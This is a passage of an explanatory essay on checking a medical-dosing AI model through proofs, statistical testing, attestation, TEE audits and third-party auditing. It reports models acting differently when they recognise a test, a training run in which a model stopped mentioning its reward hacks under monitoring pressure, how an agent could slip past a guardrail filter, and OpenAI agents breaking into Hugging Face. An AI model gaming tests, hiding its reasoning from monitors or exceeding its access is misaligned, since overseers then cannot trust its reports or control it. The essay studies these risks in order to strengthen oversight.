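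The proof doesn't involve M's weights, so the approach avoids the size limits of neural-network verification. M could be any size, and even malicious, as long as the clinic's software refused every dose that lacked a valid proof.

But if the patient's kidneys are failing and 70% of the drug remains each day, the level goes from 2 to 3.4 to about 4.4, and passes 5 on the fourth day. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this patient, whose body clears the drug more slowly than the proof assumes.

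### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that this problem is general. A proof applies to a mathematical description, and nobody has an exact description of the physical world. The harms people worry about most involve human bodies and societies, which are too complicated to model precisely. Even with such a model, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to use it.

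No one has an exact specification of "harmless". Keeping a patient's drug level below 5 mg per litre is a precise requirement, but a patient whose level meets it may be allergic to the drug, be taking another medicine that reacts with it, or die because the dose was too low. A clinic could add a clause for each of these cases, but it would have no proof that the list was complete.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by noting that a world model can be inexact if it is cautious. The clinic could allow for anything from 30% to 70% of the drug remaining, in which case the largest dose it could prove safe would be 75 mg. But patients with healthy kidneys might then get too little. In more complicated cases, if a model is cautious about everything, it may be impossible to prove any useful action safe.

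Another reply is to check the world model while the system is running, and to switch to something safer when observations don't fit the model. In the example, the level after the second dose should be at most 3. A blood test on the patient with failing kidneys would show 3.4, two days before the level became dangerous. This works because the clinic can measure the level and the harm builds up slowly. It would do little against an allergic reaction to the first dose.

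Defenders can also point out that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and that writing an assumption down makes it easier to criticise. This is a good argument for trying the approach on a power grid or a drug pump, where people understand the physics and broadly agree on what counts as failure. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, where Dickson's objection seems to me decisive for now because nobody can write down what all the acceptable answers have in common.

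### What cheaper proofs change

AI has become far better at writing proofs since Dickson raised the objection. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. AI can also build verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the neural-network competition, settling 3,108 tasks.

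Most of this progress makes it easier to prove things that people could already state exactly. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one line, and "the program never crashes" was a clear requirement long before Claude could prove it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the 123 libraries support their argument, since the project took its specifications from tests that people had already written.

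AI can write specifications too. In an experiment summarised by the website ScienceToStartup, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, although the benchmark's own scoring accepted only 81.3%. This is useful evidence about programs whose purpose someone has already described, but it doesn't show that Claude could specify a harmless answer to a medical question, where experts may disagree on the specification.

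Even a good specification may need testing against the thing it describes. In another part of the project with Theorem, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it followed a formal account of how Python behaves. To check whether the interpreter matched the standard version of Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both, OpenNET reports. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the exceptions were known edge cases. Researchers could not run this many tests on a patient to check a medical specification.

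AI's new skill at writing proofs makes them practical for much more of the software around a model, but it does not answer Dickson's objection. Easier proofs may also help indirectly, because researchers can try many world models and see which assumptions a guarantee depends on. Taylor notes that anyone can verify OpenAI's recent mathematical proofs in minutes, while checking lags behind in fields such as engineering and biotechnology. An AI could write the proof about drug levels in seconds, but the clinic would still need blood tests to find out whether a patient keeps 50% or 70% of the drug overnight.

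## What testing a model's behaviour can show

Nobody can write down exactly what makes a medical answer harmless, but a pharmacist can usually tell whether a recommended dose is dangerous. The clinic can therefore test M without a complete specification. The pharmacist asks M many questions, counts the dangerous answers and works out how high the error rate could plausibly be.

### How many clean tests it takes

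Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to a share p of questions. If the tests are independent, the chance that it gives no dangerous answers to n questions is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 questions, that is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The chance is even lower for a model with a higher rate, so seeing no dangerous answers in 3,000 questions is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

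The same reasoning works for any number of tests. Setting the chance of a clean record to 5% gives:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

So 3,000 clean tests just about support the provider's promise of fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 1,000. But if the provider's customers together ask ten million dosing questions, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 10,000 dangerous answers.

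The 95% describes the test, which a model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or more will pass at most 5% of the time. It isn't automatically the probability that M keeps the promise, because that also depends on how plausible the promise was beforehand. (Someone who starts out thinking that every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely does end up about 95% sure.)

If the pharmacist finds any dangerous answers, it takes more tests to support the same promise:

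| Dangerous answers found | Tests needed to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 4 | about 9,150 |

If a provider reports 4 dangerous errors in 5,000 questions, the observed rate is 0.8 in 1,000, but the true rate could be as high as 1.8 in 1,000 at the same level of confidence. The result therefore doesn't show that the provider has kept its promise.

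The test can also fail a good model. If M's real error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the rate the provider promised, M still has a 78% chance of making at least one dangerous error in 3,000 questions. The pharmacist should therefore allow for a few errors, and should set the number of questions in advance rather than keep testing until the figures look good.

Testing for very rare failures is impractical. If the pharmacist needs two minutes to mark an answer, 3,000 answers take 100 hours. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in a million would take 3 million answers without a failure, or about 50 years of full-time marking.

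The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the marking is correct. If the pharmacist writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, M will probably get all 30 versions of a question right or all 30 wrong. The 3,000 answers then provide little more evidence than 100 would, and support only the claim that the rate is below about 3%. If the pharmacist notices only 80% of dangerous doses, 3,000 answers in which the pharmacist found no dangerous dose support the claim that the rate is below 1.25 in 1,000.

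### Do the test questions resemble the clinic's?

The rule of three applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose M makes dangerous errors for 1 in 10,000 ordinary patients but for 1 in 50 patients with failing kidneys. Questions about failing kidneys make up 1% of the test but 10% of the questions at the clinic. M's error rate is then about 0.3 in 1,000 on the test and 2.1 in 1,000 at the clinic. M has a 41% chance of making no dangerous errors on 3,000 test questions, even though its error rate at the clinic is about twice the limit the provider promised.

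Only 30 of those test questions concern patients with failing kidneys. Taken alone, 30 answers without an error support an error rate below about 10%. If the clinic wants evidence that the provider's promise holds for these patients in particular, the pharmacist needs roughly 3,000 questions about them.

The best remedy is to draw the test questions at random from those the clinic's doctors have asked, with the patients' details removed. The results may still not hold in the future, since the clinic may take on new kinds of patients or start prescribing a new drug. The test also gives no protection against someone who searches for wordings that make M fail, because a random sample will almost never contain such wordings.

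### Does the model behave the same way when someone tests it?

A test is also misleading if M can tell it is being tested and answers more carefully. Programs such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, put the user's email address in the text that the model reads. In a study that the research lab Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether such details matter. They used 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

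Every identity gave Claude the same four kinds of task. Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really do it. It estimated its chance of solving difficult exam questions, graded answers from 1 to 10, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful. Each kind of task had about 100 items. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the grading and Sonnet 5 for everything else. These were the average differences between well-known people in AI and ordinary users:

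| What Claude did | Difference for well-known people in AI |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence that it would act as it had said | 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard question | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grade out of 10 | 0.11 lower |
| Reasoned before stating its confidence | 4 percentage points more often |
| Reasoned before answering a borderline request | 10 percentage points more often |
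| Refused a borderline request | about the same |

Claude was thus less confident and graded slightly more harshly, but it was not generally more or less willing to help these users. Its suspicion varied by person. Compared with ordinary users, it was suspicious 7.3 points less often of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more often of the linguist Emily Bender. These figures reflect Claude's reaction to a name, not the conduct or character of either person.

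Most of the average effects are small, but some individual effects are larger. When the user was named as Askell, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Invented employees of AI organisations had weaker effects than famous employees, but in the same direction, so an employer's name alone can make a difference.

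The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Her name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 of them. No model's confidence rose significantly. When the researchers ran all 280 identities on another model, GLM-5.2, the average effects were similar, but the largest came from the name of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than Askell's.

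This gives the clinic reason to be cautious about its tests, but it doesn't mean they are worthless. The study mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they graded, not how well they did demanding work. In a pilot, the researchers found no effect on several tasks with fairly clear right answers, and a dosing question may be more like those. Still, the study shows that an irrelevant detail can change a model's answers. Zhong and colleagues point out that developers often test models with made-up names and companies, so their tests could miss behaviour that only real ones bring out.

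Suppose M recognises half of the pharmacist's 3,000 questions as tests and takes more care with them. Only the other 1,500 are evidence about ordinary use, and they support a rate below 2 in 1,000. If M recognises all 3,000, a clean record is no evidence about how M treats patients. Nobody outside the provider is likely to know what share of the questions M really recognises, and the provider may not know either.

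The pharmacist can make the test harder for M to recognise by sending the questions from a doctor's account, through the clinic's usual software, in the hurried wording that doctors use. Announcing the test is particularly unhelpful. When the researchers described invented users as people who test Claude for misbehaviour, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in up to 48% of responses. The pharmacist could also ask half the questions openly as a test and disguise the rest. If M made dangerous errors more often on the disguised half, the open tests would overstate its safety.

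### Can the clinic read the model's reasoning instead?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show whether M has recognised a test. In the main runs on Claude, a second model that read the reasoning found a mention of being tested in only 1.5% of 14,066 trials, and a mention of who the user was in 0.84%. (For Sonnet, Anthropic provides only summaries of the reasoning.) The shifts in confidence remained when the researchers switched reasoning off.

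Older models mentioned the user's identity more often, with GLM-4.6 doing so in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with less than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, is an exception. OpenAI has reported an increase in reasoning about feedback and oversight, which it calls "metagaming", in tests of ability and alignment as well as in games. It warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what models write.

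Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the process that scored the model's work also put pressure on its written reasoning. The run was not part of any product. The researchers were looking for reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

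If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260, the hacks that the model mentioned would fall from 888 to about 801, and those it didn't mention would rise from 112 to about 459. Someone who read only the reasoning would wrongly conclude that hacking had fallen by a tenth. In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure made the model mention its hacks less often.

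Like Google, Anthropic has trained on reasoning in this way. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a fault that exposed the reasoning to the scoring process in 8% of training environments. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning.) It suggests that checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed the fault. A modest number of tests is very good at finding common faults. If the samples were spread evenly over the environments, the chance that all 100 missed this one would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000.

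The reasoning is still useful. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, consider it an effective but possibly fragile way to detect misbehaviour in today's models. If M writes that it plans to cheat on a test, that is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of such a passage is much weaker evidence that there isn't one. If M writes that it has adjusted a dose for failing kidneys, the pharmacist still has to check the dose.

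### Is the tested model the one in use?

Even a perfect test's result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. On LMArena, the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta advertised ranked second, while the version that people could download ranked 32nd. A developer who chose Maverick for its high ranking would have relied on thousands of real comparisons that did not apply to the version they could download.

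The same problem arises when a provider updates a model after testing it. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, notes that guidance on managing model risks assumes that a model stays fixed once someone has validated it. Some systems keep learning from the requests they handle, so they keep drifting from the tested version. If a provider updated M every week, the pharmacist would have to mark 156,000 answers a year to repeat the full test after each update.

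A changed hash proves that M has changed but not how much its answers have. Nagaraj explains that a large change to the weights may hardly affect a model's behaviour, while a small one may affect it a lot. The proposed remedy is to keep a fixed set of questions, along with the probabilities that the validated model gave to each possible answer, and to compare later versions with these. For each question, the measure of change is:

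change = sum over all answers of (old probability × ln(old probability ÷ new probability))

Suppose the tested version of M answered a question with "5 mg" 90% of the time and "10 mg" 10% of the time, and the new version gives those answers 60% and 40% of the time. The change is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.23. It would be 0 if the percentages had stayed the same. The provider could add up the changes over all the questions in the set and require a new test when the total passed a limit. This takes much less work than marking thousands of answers every week, but it would miss a change that affected only questions outside the set.

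### Attaching a test result to a model

The clinic could use attestation to confirm that the hash of the model in use matches the hash of the one that took the test. But it would still need to know that someone really ran the test on that model and got the stated result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test itself inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The provider can then keep the model's weights secret from the auditor, and the auditor can keep the questions secret from the provider, which prevents the provider from training the model on them. For the clinic, it would work like this:

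1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and on a program that marks the answers.
2. A TEE starts up with published software, creates a pair of keys and signs a report that contains the public key. The provider and the auditor check the report.
3. The provider encrypts M's weights with this key and sends them to the TEE. The auditor does the same with the questions and the marking program.
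4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither M nor the marking program can tamper with the TEE's records.
5. The TEE signs a record that ties the hashes of M, the questions and the marking program to the final score, and publishes it in a transparency log.
6. The TEE that will answer the clinic's questions downloads this record and loads the provider's model. If the model's hash differs from the one in the record, it shuts down.
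7. The clinic sends an encrypted question. With the answer it gets a signed statement that links the question, the answer, the model's hash and the score.

The clinic can keep that last statement. If M recommends a dangerous dose, the clinic can use it to show a regulator that the same model passed the audit and gave this answer to this question, so the audit missed something.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's TEE and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Amazon's TEE does not include a graphics chip, so they had to use the ordinary processor and compress the weights to 4 bits. They compared this with the uncompressed model on a graphics chip:

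| | In the TEE | On a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost at 21.7 times, but by their own prices that figure compares an ordinary processor without a TEE to a graphics chip. With the TEE, it is about 48 times. The sums are still small. If M were a model of this size and wrote 500 tokens for each of 3,000 questions, the audit would cost $87 and take a little over nine days, compared with $1.80 and two hours on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect a TEE with a suitable graphics chip to cut the extra cost to about five times.

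The design's optional compression step creates a more awkward problem. A TEE compresses M and certifies that the small version came from the full one. The provider can then have the small version audited and run the full one for customers, arguing that the audit is a reasonable approximation. But the table shows that the two versions can behave differently, though part of the gap in correct answers comes from other settings. Auditing one version and running the other brings back the mismatch that the audit is supposed to rule out, so the clinic should ask for an audit of the exact version it will use.

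The score also depends on how the auditor marks the answers. The prototype marked an answer wrong if its marking program could not read it, which gave a score of 51.4%. Leaving those answers out would raise the score to 57.4%. The prototype also skipped prompts that were too long for the model. Since only the auditor and the regulator see the marking program, the clinic has to trust them to make such choices sensibly.

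### Proving something about code that stays secret

If part of the software around a model is also secret, the clinic can't read the program behind the hash in an attestation report. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026) proposed a way to prove that the program has a stated property without revealing the program. This approach is known as property-based attestation.

It takes two certificates, each signed by a TEE running software that anyone can inspect. With the toy hashes used for the clinic's server, they might read:

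- Build certificate: source code with the hash 31 compiles to a program with the hash 80.
- Audit certificate: source code with the hash 31 passed the following checks.

The provider sends the clinic both certificates, and the clinic's software asks the running server for an attestation report. If the report gives the program's hash as 80, the clinic can conclude, without seeing the program or its source code, that the program came from code that passed the checks. The clinic would catch a provider that had a clean program audited and then ran a different one, because the hashes would not match.

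The checks can include a security scan, a review by an AI model, a fuzz test or a formal proof, and they differ greatly in strength. Imamura notes that a proof checker can establish a theorem, while a fuzz test only records that no failure occurred during that run. The rule of three applies equally to signed and unsigned test results.

The method could also cover a model's weights. A TEE would run a test on the weight file and certify the score, and an open-source server would report the hash of the weights it had loaded. So far this is only a sketch. The prototype scans small Python programs for security problems and issues the audit certificate, but does not implement the rest of the chain.

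Imamura also warns that a provider may commission many audits and show customers only the good ones. Suppose M's error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 random questions without a dangerous answer. If the provider runs the audit 20 times with fresh questions, the chance of at least one clean result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Every signature on the clean certificate would be valid. Customers can partly protect themselves by specifying the audit in advance. They could also insist that the auditor log every audit when it starts, so that abandoned audits are also on record.

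The provider can reuse the audit certificates for every customer, which keeps the cost down. But if researchers find a flaw in the chips that signed them, the chip maker may revoke its approval of those chips' old firmware, and the provider then has to run the audits again. Because of attacks such as extracting signing keys with a $1,000 device, Imamura recommends running the audits on a neutral cloud company's machines rather than the provider's own.

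### Checking each answer

An audit tests M once, before the clinic uses it. Proof-of-Guardrail, a system built by Jin and colleagues, instead proves that a safety filter checked each answer. A published program containing the filter runs in a TEE. The hardware measures this program, and then the developer loads the AI agent, which can stay secret. All the agent's inputs and outputs must pass through the program, and the TEE signs a record of each question and answer.

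Running in the trusted execution environment (TEE) made the filters and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. The average time to write a response, for example, rose from 2.1 seconds to 2.8. Signing the record added about a tenth of a second, and a user could check the signed record in 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times as much as the smallest ordinary machine that could run the agent, but still under $5 a day.

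The proof is only as useful as the filter. Suppose M gives 2 dangerous answers in 1,000 and a filter catches 54% of them, the share of unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 caught in the tests. About 0.9 in 1,000 would still reach a doctor, just within the limit the provider promised. But Llama Guard was not built to check doses, so the clinic would need to test a dosing filter separately. Filters also raise false alarms, and 41% of the items that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe were safe.

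The hardware also does not measure the agent, so if the published program has a flaw that lets the agent run its own commands inside the TEE, the agent could get around the filter while the records still looked normal. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only text instructions, which can't run as code. They also warn against treating the proof as a proof of safety. Even without such a flaw, a financial news agent could get misleading advice past the filter with a genuine proof attached to every message. They recommend that users ask for proofs only of filters that researchers have tested and consider good practice.

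### Adding up the risks

The case for trusting M's doses now depends on several things being true at once, and each could be false. The clinic can put a limit on the total risk by adding up the separate ones:

chance that at least one link fails ≤ sum of the links' separate chances of failing

Suppose the clinic could be in any of 100 equally likely situations. In 4 of them the test questions are unlike the real ones, and in 2 the provider is running a different model. At most 6 situations have at least one of these problems, and fewer if some have both.

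With invented figures, the clinic's chain might look like this:

| What could be wrong | Chance |
|---|---|
| M's error rate on questions like the test's is 1 in 1,000 or more, and the clean record was luck | 5% |
| The test questions are unlike the clinic's | 4% |
| M recognised the test and took more care | 3% |
| Someone forged the signed test result | 1% |
| The model in use is not the one tested | 2% |
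| Total | at most 15% |

The clinic can therefore be at least 85% confident that the whole chain holds. The 15% limit on the chance of at least one problem applies however the five problems are related, which makes it safer than multiplying the separate probabilities. Multiplying gives 14.2%, but it assumes the problems are independent. They probably aren't, since an attacker with a stolen signing key could forge both the test result and the report on which model is running.

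The method's total becomes useless when there are many links, since 25 links with a 4% risk each add up to 100%. It also includes only the risks that someone thought to list. The clinic might have left out a pharmacist who overlooks certain errors, or a flaw in the program that serves the model. The first figure in the table comes from the rule of three and an open-minded starting point, but the others are judgements, and another expert might well double some of them.

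Rough figures can still show where more effort would help. Hardware that made forging a test result impossible would reduce the total only from 15% to 14%. If the pharmacist instead drew the test from the clinic's own past questions, the total would fall from 15% to 12%, assuming this cut the risk of unrepresentative questions from 4% to 1%. Doubling the number of clean tests to 6,000 would reduce the total from 15% to just over 10%. A model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would then have only a 0.25% chance of a clean record, so the first risk would almost disappear.

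## Independent audits, and who checks the auditors

The clinic's pharmacist can test M's answers, but the provider knows things that such tests won't reveal, such as how often M has failed before and which test results the provider left unpublished. An auditor is an outsider who sees some of this information and reports whether the provider's claims are true. The clinic then has to decide how much to trust the auditor, whom the provider probably chose and paid.

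### What an outside auditor adds

A company's own testers usually know its systems best. But they work for managers who want to release a product, and members of a close team often keep their doubts to themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders help with both problems. They point out that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety issues, which the developers then fixed. (Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Several authors of the newer paper work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from its recommendations.)

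The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of what can go wrong without outside auditors. Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. Some of its employees were supposed to represent the regulator in this work, but in internal surveys 39% of them reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

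An auditor also writes its own report. If its contract allows, the report can include results that the provider would have left out.

### What auditors get to see

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors who can only send a model questions will miss too much. They distinguished "black-box" access (questions and answers) from "grey-box" access to some of the model's workings, "white-box" access to its weights, and "outside-the-box" access to things like training data and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues, who include Casper, use the same terms. For the clinic's model, the differences would look roughly like this:

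| Access | What an auditor could establish | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | How often M gives dangerous doses on the questions asked | Failures that none of the questions set off |
| Token probabilities and written reasoning | Whether M came close to giving a dangerous dose | Abilities and faults that M doesn't show |
| Weights | Whether retraining M or searching inside it brings out a hidden fault | What the provider does with M |
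| Internal documents and logs | Whether the provider ran its tests as described, and which results it left out | Practices that nobody wrote down |
| Staff | How people really make decisions, for example when a release is late | Whatever they don't know or won't say |

An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate how each small change to a question affects the model's score for a dangerous answer, and keep making the changes that raise it most. An auditor who can only ask the model questions has to guess which changes to try. Having the weights also lets the auditor retrain the model. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to, and a little retraining can remove the refusal.

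For the clinic's privacy worries, documents and staff are probably more useful than weights. A model's weights would not have revealed Together AI's store of test samples or MiniMax's security log, both of which held customers' data, but an engineer might have mentioned them early in an audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes his view that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. This exaggerates, because an auditor can search a million documents for a known incident, but an auditor who doesn't know what to search for needs to ask staff.

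Most evaluators get much less access than this. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, most had the same access as ordinary users, and the few who could test a model before its release rarely had more than a few weeks. Some providers switched to a weaker or quantized model when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. Companies often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions.

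Companies have good reason to be cautious about giving auditors a copy of the weights, because the auditors could lose it. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors, much as buyers inspect a rival's secrets before a merger. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried an evaluation inside secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, though only on small systems.

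### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit should state how much confidence it supports, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Carelessness, and test results picked to look good | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
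| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

They call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for every developer whose models are within a year of the best, and level 2 in the near term for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon. Level 4 borrows from arms control, where inspectors have to consider that the other side may cheat.

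The first two levels are much better at finding mistakes than lies. Suppose, with invented figures, that 75% of providers have good safeguards, 20% are careless and 5% lie. Suppose also that a level 2 audit catches 80% of the careless ones but only 10% of the liars, and never fails a good provider. After a clean report, the chance that the clinic's provider is good rises from 75% to about 90%. But the chance that it is lying also rises, from 5% to 5.4%, because the audit removes mostly careless providers from the pool.

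An accurate audit can also give a misleading picture of the company. Like a test, it may not cover the version of the model that the clinic uses. An audit of only NEAR AI's confidential service would have missed the older system from which the intruder took chat histories. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to list the conditions it depends on and to expire when any of them no longer holds. Attestation could automate part of this by showing when the model has changed.

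### Who has agreed to an audit

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

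1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

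The accord set no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some on 3 December. Each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract and still have no findings a year later.

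The clinic shouldn't expect much from these audits, even if they go well, because the accord concentrates on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor could find the controls against all of these in order without asking M any questions about doses.

California has gone further, though its main scheme is also voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, on 9 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 sets criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the California Senate's announcement, but the state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first verifiers (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026).

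AB 1405 is stricter. The state must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A pharmacist who tests M for the clinic's own purposes would presumably not have to register. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would set up its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

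Britain started with the auditors' qualifications. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) planned a consortium to write a code of ethics and list the skills auditors need, as groundwork for certifying individual professionals. It also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it must get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators.

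None of these schemes yet defines a good audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might even assess controls it had helped design. The gap is real, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation.

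The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published an early standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. It governs how evaluators work but doesn't specify how safe a model has to be.

### Evaluators at the next desk

Amodei proposed a much closer arrangement on 12 September, in an essay that urged the industry to slow down. AI companies would take independent evaluators into their offices so that outsiders could confirm that the companies were slowing down. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found.

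Critics think this would soon make the evaluators part of the company. Chiodo told Krywko that the evaluators would get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both have some commercial interest in how companies arrange audits, because Chiodo has worked as an auditor and Edwards directs a consultancy.

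Chiodo's two main demands conflict, because auditors who need to talk to staff will get to know them. The usual answer is to keep the access but limit how long any one person has it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, bases inspectors at nuclear plants but has long restricted how many years an inspector can stay at the same plant. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits. Both rules would make it less likely that an auditor was hoping for a job at the company, though auditors and staff could still become friends.

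Anthropic would keep the right to redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but Amodei wrote that it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks Anthropic's argument fails as soon as it reserves any such right, and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. An unfavourable finding will often contain something proprietary, so the rule leaves a lot of room for judgement.

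Some findings have to stay secret, like some of the details left out of system cards, but outside review is a partial solution. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the full version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and could say publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to take Anthropic's word for what it removed.

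Embedded evaluators could also help with models that detect tests. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being watched, which mostly means looking at real use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. A clinic should also object, because the real conversations include its patients' notes. A provider that has promised not to keep those conversations has nothing to show an evaluator unless it breaks the promise or asks customers for an exception.

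### METR and OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated, using about $400,000 of credits for running AI models that OpenAI provided free. Stan reports that METR used the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

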